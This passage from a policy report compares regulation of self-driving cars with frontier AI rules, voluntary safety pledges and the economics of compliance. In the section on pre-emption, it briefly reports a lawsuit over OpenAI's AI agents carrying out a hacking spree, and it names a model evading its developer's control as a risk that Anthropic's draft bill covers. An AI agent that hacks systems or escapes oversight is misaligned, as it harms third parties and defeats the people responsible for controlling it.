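Texas has taken a lighter approach. A 2017 law let companies run driverless cars without a special permit if the cars were registered, insured, equipped to record data and able to obey traffic laws. It also stopped cities from adding their own rules. Texas therefore had no self-driving permit to revoke when Avride's cars were crashing in Dallas and Austin. Since late May 2026, a newer law has required companies to get state authorisation before they operate commercially with no human driver. ABC13 Houston's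 *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports the law alongside recent incidents in which one Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. Texas can now suspend an authorisation, but it grants one largely on the company's own statement that it meets the conditions.

*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states are also writing rules for driverless trucks as companies move from testing to deployment, amid public wariness and some litigation. A truck may cross several states in a day, so differences between state rules matter more to its operator than to a robotaxi company that works in one city.

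### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 5 February 2026. The bill would bar a manufacturer from selling a car with an automated driving system unless the manufacturer had developed a safety case. The safety case would have to set out claims, arguments and evidence supporting the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury.

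The bill lists what a safety case must contain, including the system's hardware and software, the conditions it can handle, the company's analysis of hazards and its criteria for acceptable performance. The company must also explain how the car meets a list of competencies, such as responding to pedestrians, emergency crews and school buses, obeying traffic law, and recognising when conditions exceed what it can handle. NHTSA may choose to add detail to these competencies. By 30 September 2027, it must issue a safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system. If it misses that date, it must explain why in a report to Congress.

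Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a manufacturer would have to show its safety case to NHTSA only when the agency asked for it. The bill gives the states and the public no right to see it. NHTSA had also proposed using safety cases in AV STEP, but an independent assessor would have examined each one before the company joined the program. The bill would make safety cases compulsory without requiring an independent assessor. It would also give companies much of what AV STEP offered as an incentive, because NHTSA could no longer require manual controls in a car designed only for driverless use, as long as passengers could make it stop and get out safely.

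The bill would also replace the crash reporting order for Levels 3 to 5 with a national data repository, while leaving Level 2 systems under the existing order.

| | Crash reporting order | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes covered | Serious crashes and many that only damage property | Those involving a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag, a pedestrian or similar road user, or towing |
| Deadline for a serious crash | Five days after the company has notice | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after notice, whichever is later |
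| Mileage | Not required | Every quarter, ending five years after the final rule |
| End date | April 2028, unless NHTSA renews it | None, except for mileage |

Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist on 1 March and its operator finds out that day. The report is due by 6 March under the current order and would be due by 31 March under the bill. By then, a company that changes its software weekly could have altered the system several times before NHTSA heard about the crash.

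Losing reports of minor crashes would probably do more harm than the delay. None of Avride's 16 crashes sent anyone to hospital, so under the bill the company would have had to report only those that involved towing or an airbag deployment, and NHTSA might not have seen a pattern. But regulators would finally get the mileage they need to calculate crash rates. Congress could require companies to report both minor crashes and mileage.

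### Which state rules the bill would displace

The bill would bar states from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the manufacture, sale or introduction into interstate commerce of a system or car for which the manufacturer had developed a safety case. It would also bar them from requiring manufacturers to report information about any crash that the repository covers. States could still enforce requirements identical to the federal ones.

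The bill expressly preserves state authority over traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment. Complying with the bill's main duties does not exempt a company from common-law liability.

It is unclear whether California's permits would remain valid under the bill. The DMV controls whether a company may operate its cars on public roads, but the bill mentions only sale and introduction into commerce, not operation. California could defend the freeway restriction under its authority over traffic. Waymo could reply that a robotaxi is worth little if it can't drive, so refusing a permit amounts to a partial ban on selling it. Courts would have to settle this, and until they did, companies would lack the certainty the bill is supposed to give them.

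The ban on state crash-reporting requirements would apply only to the more serious crashes, which the repository covers. California could still require a report of a dented bumper or a car that drove into a construction zone, but not of a death. State agencies would have to get information about the serious crashes from NHTSA, under federal confidentiality rules.

The timing is also a problem. The ban on state prohibitions would apply once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if NHTSA had not yet written a rule on what evidence was sufficient. State crash reports could end before the federal repository opened. The bill required NHTSA to set up the repository by 30 September 2026, so Congress would at least need to change that date.

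### The dispute over who should read the safety cases

The industry argues for one national standard because a company uses largely the same driving software everywhere. If each state demanded different evidence, the argument goes, engineers would spend time satisfying regulators without making the cars any safer, and a company might avoid smaller states. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Hilary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation told a House hearing in January that the United States needed national standards to lead other countries. Jeff Farrah, who heads the self-driving industry's association, praised the bill's "clear rules, strong safety standards", according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*.

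These are good reasons for a single test of how the software drives. They don't justify barring states from requiring crash reports, since a company could send the same form to the state and federal governments. Under the bill, each manufacturer would choose its own criteria for acceptable performance, so there would be no single test.

Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, testified on a draft in January. His main objection was that manufacturers wouldn't have to submit their safety cases. He compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in" (Brooks, 2026). He also objected that the draft would weaken state authority over matters such as insurance, registration and traffic law. The version that Latta introduced three weeks later explicitly protects state authority over most of the matters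 Brooks listed, but it still doesn't require manufacturers to submit their safety cases.

Supporters could reply that US carmakers have always certified their own vehicles and that NHTSA could request a safety case at any time. But under the traditional system, NHTSA can buy a car and repeat the test in the relevant standard, which it can't do when the manufacturer sets its own pass mark. NHTSA might also have no reason to request the safety case for a new car that hasn't crashed. Congress could meet the objection by requiring manufacturers to file each safety case, which they would already have written, before deployment.

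Brooks preferred the approach of another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which would write the crash reporting order into law and extend it to incidents other than crashes. Such a rule could cover incidents like the one involving the three cars on Highway 101.

### Where the self-driving bills stand

Latta and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had introduced similar legislation in 2017, 2020 and 2021 without success. This time Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill, though she said she still expected a bipartisan law. The bill was on the agenda for the 10 February meeting of the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade (2026), and the subcommittee approved it 12 to 11. Opponents worried about pre-emption and thin reporting requirements. Unions had also resisted the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous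 Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

The full committee sent 16 bills to the House on 21 May, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). They included the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which the committee approved by 48 votes to 1, but not the SELF DRIVE Act. The tracking site Congress Docket lists the February vote as the SELF DRIVE Act's last action.

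Legislation on driverless trucks has made more progress. In May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with a section on driverless commercial vehicles. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, summarise its terms. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to demonstrate that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would turn the existing crash reporting requirements into formal rules instead of cutting them back. It would also confirm that existing federal pre-emption on truck safety extends to driverless trucks. The comparison with human drivers would give the department something to measure, unlike the term "unreasonable risk".

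Leaders of the energy and commerce committee had hoped to include the SELF DRIVE Act in the final transport package. That package was still not law on 18 November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) described a campaign to abandon it. Democrats won the House in the November elections, and Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the transportation committee, has said he won't start from scratch. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

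### Executive action against state AI laws

Congress has already rejected one attempt to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws, without creating federal safety duties to replace them. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Department of Commerce to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft law that would override conflicting state rules, but not those on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI.

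An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Department of Justice would have to persuade a court that the law was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI safety for SB 53 to conflict with. One constitutional argument is that a state may not unduly burden trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of those pigs were raised outside California.

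Developers may have a better argument against SB 53 on free speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech and similar content. A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions about risk. California could answer that safety procedures and test results are facts about a product, and that governments have more freedom to make sellers disclose such facts.

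New York and Illinois enacted their own laws despite the order. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act days later, in December 2025, and amendments to it in March 2026. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026.

### Federal bills on frontier AI

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would pre-empt state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October the pair's FRONTIER Act had become the main frontier safety bill before Congress.

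A time limit makes pre-emption less risky, because states get their powers back if the federal rules prove too weak. But three years is a long time in this field. If a three-year bar began in January 2027 and covered the Illinois act, the independent audits due to start in 2028 would have to wait until 2030.

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

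According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Officials would have to prove this in court.

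The figures match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but California uses them to determine which dangers a developer must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could act, so officials could not block a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people.

The "imminent" requirement may be even harder to meet. California's DMV could cite cars that had already driven into a construction zone, but officials might know that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon without knowing of anyone who planned to use it that way. If the developer had released the weights by the time a plot came to light, a court order could not recall the copies.

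| Rule or proposal | Who can stop a car or model | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| California's self-driving permits | The DMV | A finding that the cars are a hazard; the company must then show that it has fixed the problem |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | The state can seek penalties but can't block a model |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A decision that restricting the model is necessary and appropriate |
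| Anthropic's draft | The federal government, through a court | Proof of a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. That criticism is strongest if the new test would replace other powers the government might use in an emergency. If those powers remained, the draft would give the government a way to block a model, which federal law does not clearly provide now. Critics also objected that evaluators would not need a licence. Registration would let the Department of Commerce know who the evaluators are, but licensing would also let it reject incompetent ones.

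A good argument for involving a court is that a government that can block models on its own authority might use that power against a company whose politics it dislikes, or to help a competitor. But Congress could let officials suspend a release for a few days and then require them to justify the suspension to a judge. In an emergency, that would be safer than leaving the model available while a court considers the case.

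Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. It conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part. The draft would pre-empt only some state AI laws, most likely the frontier safety acts in California, New York and Illinois, which deal with the same risks as the draft.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published her own principles for AI legislation in October. They include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). As of early December 2026, none of these AI proposals had become law. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it, and Anthropic's draft and Cantwell's principles are not yet bills.

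### When a national rule would widen coverage

A national rule can protect people in states that have no law of their own. But a federal law that overrides state laws without imposing equivalent duties takes protection away from people in the states that have those laws and gives it to nobody else.

Federal law would probably extend protection to more people for cars than for AI. California's freeway order does nothing for a construction worker in Phoenix, whereas a federal order could protect workers in every state. Frontier developers usually offer the same models across the country, so people in Texas also benefit when SB 53 makes OpenAI publish and follow a safety framework. A national copy of SB 53 would therefore change little, and a weaker version would leave almost everyone worse off. To add much protection, a federal AI law would have to include duties or powers that the states lack,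 such as compulsory testing or access to classified intelligence about threats.

Pre-emption could also affect laws unrelated to AI safety frameworks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' hacking, accusing the company of obstructing state investigations and lacking proper safeguards. If Congress overrode all state laws "relating to" AI, OpenAI could argue that even general consumer protection law no longer applied to such conduct. The SELF DRIVE Act avoids some of this risk for cars by listing the state powers it preserves, and a federal AI bill could do the same.

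Congress could also delay overriding state law until a matching federal duty is in force, so that neither carmakers nor AI developers are left without rules in the meantime. For incident reports, Congress may not need to override the states, because all three state acts let developers follow an equivalent federal standard once one exists.

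## Why companies comply, and what each approach costs

Whether a safety rule comes from Sacramento, Brussels or Washington, the companies it covers still have to decide whether to follow it. A simple model of that decision compares the cost of complying with the expected cost of getting caught. A company complies if

C < p × (F + L)

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone detects a breach, F is the penalty, and L is the business the company loses when people find out. For a voluntary commitment, F is zero, so only p and L can keep a company to its word.

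### The arithmetic of fines

The state laws on frontier AI set a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The smallest developers those laws can fine have about $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%. The EU can fine up to 3% of annual revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the larger developer. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to fine it that much.

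A safety test can easily cost a large developer more than $1 million, mostly through delay. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 5%, delaying its release by a week for a test would cost the company about $48 million in sales. The fine alone would not be a good enough reason to run the test, even if the company were certain to be caught skipping it.

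The decision also depends on what competitors do. Suppose that Tarn, the imaginary developer, has grown to $5 billion in revenue, and that its test for biological risks costs $5 million. If it skips the test, it has a one-in-four chance of being found out and losing $40 million of business to a more careful rival. If the rival skips the test too, testing also loses Tarn $20 million of sales while the test runs, bringing the total cost to $25 million. Being found out for skipping the test would then lose Tarn only $10 million, because its customers couldn't switch to a more careful rival.

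| | Cost of testing | Expected cost of skipping, with no fine | With a $1 million fine | With a $150 million fine (3% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival tests | $5 million | $10 million | $10.25 million | $47.5 million |
| The rival skips | $25 million | $2.5 million | $2.75 million | $40 million |

With no fine or a $1 million fine, Tarn tests only if its rival does. The large fine makes Tarn test either way. It would also make a similar rival test, which would bring Tarn's cost back down to $5 million. A careful company can therefore benefit from a mandate, because the mandate binds its competitors.

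The last column assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine, which regulators rarely do. Cruise paid about 1% of NHTSA's maximum for its incomplete crash reports. At that rate, Tarn would expect a fine of $1.5 million and would go back to copying its rival. Better detection would help, but it would not be enough on its own. If the rival skips the test and Tarn is certain to get caught, a $1 million fine and the lost business still come to only $11 million.

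The model leaves out several things. Some executives and engineers would run the test almost regardless of what it cost, because they think it matters. Staff can also threaten to resign or to talk to a regulator, but Cruise left the dragging out of its reports even though many employees knew about it. A court order to run the test would change Tarn's decision more fundamentally. Tarn couldn't treat the fine as a fee for skipping the test, because the judge could keep raising the penalty until it obeyed. Many breaches are also mistakes. No fine could have made Anthropic correct a faulty internet setting that nobody there had noticed, though the prospect of one might have persuaded it to check sooner.

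### A model of the AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies how decisions like Tarn's spread through an industry. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing best.

In their model, two developers race to finish a technology that takes about 100 steps. At each step, a developer either works safely, which costs 1 unit, or cuts corners, which costs nothing and is faster (1.5 times as fast in their main example). The developers share a small income along the way, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000 units, or half of it in a tie. If the winner cut corners, a disaster may wipe out everything it gained.

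The prize is so large that the other sums hardly matter. Two developers get half of it each whether both are careful or both are reckless, but reckless ones get it 1.5 times as quickly. If r is the chance of disaster from recklessness, the pair does better by cutting corners when 1.5 × (1 − r) is more than 1, which is true when r is below 33%.

A single developer has a stronger temptation to cut corners, because doing so against a careful opponent wins it the whole prize. Suppose it thinks its opponent is equally likely to be careful or reckless. If it works safely, it gets half the prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a reckless one. If it cuts corners, it gets the whole prize or half of it, respectively, and 1.5 times as quickly, unless there is a disaster. Cutting corners yields more on average until the chance of disaster reaches 78%.

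| Chance of disaster | What is best for the developers together | What they do without any rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 33% to 78% | Work safely | Cut corners |
| Above 78% | Work safely | Work safely |

Han and colleagues then added penalties that slow a developer down. If everyone who cuts corners can be penalized, a strong penalty that takes little to impose makes developers work safely even in the top row, where doing so counts as a loss in the model. A weak penalty leaves many of them cutting corners in the middle row. A regulator could avoid both errors by penalizing only risky projects, but it usually can't tell how risky a new technology is until people are using it.

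The alternative is to let developers choose before the race whether to commit to working safely, and to penalize only those that commit and then break the commitment. Committed developers work safely with each other. When they face one that has refused to commit, most of them cut corners too, so refusing brings no advantage. This arrangement got close to the best outcome in all three rows of the table, whether the other developer or an outside institution imposed the penalty. But when the penalty was small compared with the loss to the developer imposing it, some developers broke their commitments.

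The result therefore doesn't support promises without penalties. It also doesn't support penalizing every developer that takes risks, but this second conclusion is weaker because a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that caused it. That is why the model can treat a 30% chance of disaster as acceptable in exchange for speed. If a disaster also harmed the public by ten times the value of the prize, cutting corners would be best overall only when the chance of disaster was below about 3%. For a technology that might kill large numbers of bystanders, the range of risk levels at which strict penalties do harm could be very small.

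In the model, developers that have made a commitment cut corners whenever they race against one that refused to make it. Cutting corners protects them from losing, but it is bad for everyone else if the technology is dangerous. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

### The automatic braking pledge

Carmakers have kept a safety promise that carried no fine for breaking it. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that they would make automatic emergency braking standard. The system detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't. The carmakers agreed to include it in at least 95% of vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds in the production year that ended in August 2023, and in the same share of those weighing up to 10,000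 pounds three years later.

IIHS (2016) published the terms of the automakers' pledge to make automatic emergency braking standard. The companies submitted annual progress figures to a public docket, and Consumer Reports helped monitor them. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the brakes standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

By 2020, ten companies had already reached the target, but five had equipped less than half of their vehicles (IIHS, *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*, 2020). All 20 met the first deadline (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023). In December 2026, IIHS announced that they had also met the second (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

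Nearly every carmaker signed, so there is no group of non-signatories to compare them with. Many would have fitted the brakes anyway, since buyers look at safety ratings and the technology was already on sale. But the deadline seems to have sped up the slowest companies. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche equipped between 70% and 75% of their light vehicles in 2022, and between 96% and 99% a year later, when the target was due.

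The companies had promised something fairly easy. A car passed if its automatic brakes cut its speed by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, so a car could pass by hitting the target at 15 instead of 25. Companies could also average their heavier vehicles with their lighter ones. In 2023, General Motors already met the combined requirement even though only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds had the brakes.

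The federal rule is far more demanding. Congress ordered it in November 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. By NHTSA's estimate, the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries every year. It gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply.

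On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. A car can have automatic braking and still fail the new tests, so that figure doesn't rebut NHTSA's argument. But the carmakers still had almost three years before the original deadline, and extending it when they fall behind gives them less reason to hurry.

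The pledge put basic automatic emergency braking in almost every new car at least six years before the law will require a better version. The pledge could not deliver the better version because no company had promised it.

### Responsible Care and nuclear inspections

The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Companies set their own targets and graded themselves each year, and the association had never expelled a member for failing.

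In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry. By 1996, 160 of the companies belonged to the programme.

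Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that joining did not help. They also considered whether members might have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. They measured only emissions, so the programme could have helped in other ways, such as by preventing accidents.

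Nuclear power companies went further and inspected one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other companies to examine each plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work King and Lenox discuss, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

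| | What companies promised | Who checked | What could happen to a company that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking pledge | To equip 95% of vehicles | NHTSA, IIHS and Consumer Reports, from the companies' figures | Bad publicity, and a federal rule |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | To follow the codes, with targets of their own | The companies themselves | Expulsion, which never happened |
| Nuclear inspections | To meet the institute's operating standards | Inspection teams from outside the company | A shutdown by the federal regulator |

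In the two programmes that worked, companies made a promise that others could measure, someone outside the company followed it up, and a regulator could step in. King later found, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

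Three cases can't prove a general rule, and the two successes had other advantages. The brakes were cheap compared with the price of a car. There were few nuclear companies, and government regulation reduced competition between them. There are also few frontier developers, but they compete intensely, and one that kept a promise to delay a model could lose a large part of its business. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They use the examples of aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary programmes can make good use of AI companies' expertise. That is plausible for work that benefits all the companies, such as better test methods, but less so for promises that would put one company behind another.

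### What mandates cost

The best argument against relying on mandates is that regulators may take years to write them. In laws passed in 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 safety rules. By April 2022, NHTSA had finished six and had not started three, according to GAO's *Implementing Leading Practices Could Improve Management of Mandated Rulemakings and Reports* (2022), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress. NHTSA missed the deadline for every finished rule that had one, by about five months to nearly six years.

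Some of the delay came from the difficulty of the work. NHTSA had spent more than ten years on a rule for how child seats should perform in side-on crashes, which required engineers to design a new test and a new crash dummy. Emergencies also took up staff time. Lawyers assigned to a rule about recall notices had to deal with the recall of tens of millions of Takata airbags instead.

Politics mattered too. Of the 47 rules that NHTSA began between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020, 42 were meant to reduce regulation. Even when Congress orders an agency to write a rule, it can't easily make an unwilling administration hurry.

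NHTSA issued rules faster when it had more money. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) counts 37 final rules in three years, which the agency attributes partly to extra funding from the 2021 infrastructure law. By then it had completed 38 of 57 rules that Congress had ordered in 2012, 2015 and 2021. The improvement on GAO's earlier count of six out of 22 is smaller than it looks, because GAO left out minor rules and NHTSA's list seems to include some. The agency has since lost many of the people who do this work. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, a 30% cut, according to Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

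Congress could also require NHTSA to plan better. GAO found that the agency properly scheduled the review of its draft rules, but not the earlier research and drafting. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that an amended version of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would require the agency to fix this. A schedule would help Congress spot delays, but it wouldn't replace the 236 employees the agency has lost.

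Supporters of mandates can reply that NHTSA issued its crash reporting order without writing a new rule. A legislature that gives an AI regulator the same general power to demand information can avoid most of the wait for rulemaking, at least for reporting requirements.

Rules can also go out of date, and an agency that took six years to write a rule may take as long to correct it. Voluntary promises can become outdated too. IIHS replaced its original braking test with a harder one in 2024, but the carmakers' pledge kept the old standard until it ended. A company can change a promise quickly, which helps if it wants to strengthen the promise but also lets it weaken the promise just as fast.

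Complying costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A compliance team of ten people at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which is 0.6% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.006% for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies may therefore tolerate a mandate that keeps competitors out. The state AI laws reduce the burden on smaller developers by exempting them from the most expensive duties, but the public is then less protected against harm from those developers.

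Companies may also do only what a mandate requires. A developer that would have run ten tests may run six if the law requires only six. Public ratings can counteract this by rewarding companies that go beyond the minimum, and IIHS credits its own ratings with helping to get pedestrian detection into most new cars. NHTSA has been slower to toughen its five-star safety ratings. In September 2025, after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures, it postponed tougher tests by a year, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

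That delay is also an example of industry influence. Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the braking rule, and when the agency left it mostly intact, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal court to review it. The government soon had the case put on hold and later proposed the two extra years.

But companies often know things that a regulator doesn't. NHTSA corrected an error in one of its pedestrian tests when it responded to their petitions (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The carmakers' worry about sudden, unnecessary braking is also a real safety concern. Industry influence is a stronger objection to voluntary commitments than to mandates, since companies can usually write the commitments themselves, whereas NHTSA had to publish its reasons for the delay and invite comments on it.

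NHTSA estimates that the rule would save 360 lives a year. If carmakers could have met the 2029 deadline, moving it to 2031 would therefore lead to about 720 more deaths.

### What promises cost

When one company causes a disaster, the public tends to blame the whole industry, so every company gains if the others behave well, even if it doesn't. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this free-rider problem and two related ones. Bad performers may join a programme to improve their image, and members may stop trying after joining.

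The braking pledge mostly avoided free riders because almost every carmaker signed it. AI commitments have had less success because important developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed either of the two main sets of commitments. A mandate can have the same problem if it applies only within one jurisdiction. Han and colleagues think an international institution would probably have to enforce commitments in an AI race, and no such institution exists yet.

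Promises can also reassure people when they shouldn't. King and Lenox describe how a shared code can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. After an accident, a company can point to its membership as evidence that it took care. Members of Responsible Care were on average dirtier than their peers, so anyone who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been misled.

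Defenders of voluntary commitments can answer that a published commitment gives outsiders a standard to judge the company by. Researchers could score AI companies on the White House commitments only because the companies had made them. This works when outsiders can find out what the company did. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because a federal law required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not their owners had joined the program. Without that law, the public would have had little more than the members' self-assessments.

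Promises between competitors also carry a legal risk. US antitrust law forbids companies from agreeing to restrict competition, and customers harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

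The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed to slow down. Several executives can make similar public statements because each believes them, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour is not enough on its own. But if the companies did agree, good intentions would be a poor defence. In 1978, the court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Two developers that privately agreed to delay their next models by six months would take a serious legal risk, even if they were right about the danger.

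Antitrust law also makes it harder for an industry to punish members that break a promise. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. Antitrust law matters less for promises that leave companies free to compete. The carmakers agreed on a minimum standard for brakes and could still compete to build better ones. AI developers that share a test method, or warn each other about a security flaw, are in a similar position.

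There are good reasons not to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law altogether. In 1969, US carmakers settled a government case that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. An AI company could likewise describe an agreement as a safety measure when its main purpose was to avoid spending money on competing with other developers.

A mandate avoids most of this risk, because each company is obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. US courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Developers that want the whole industry to slow down therefore face much less legal risk if they ask Congress to require a slowdown than if they agree to one among themselves.
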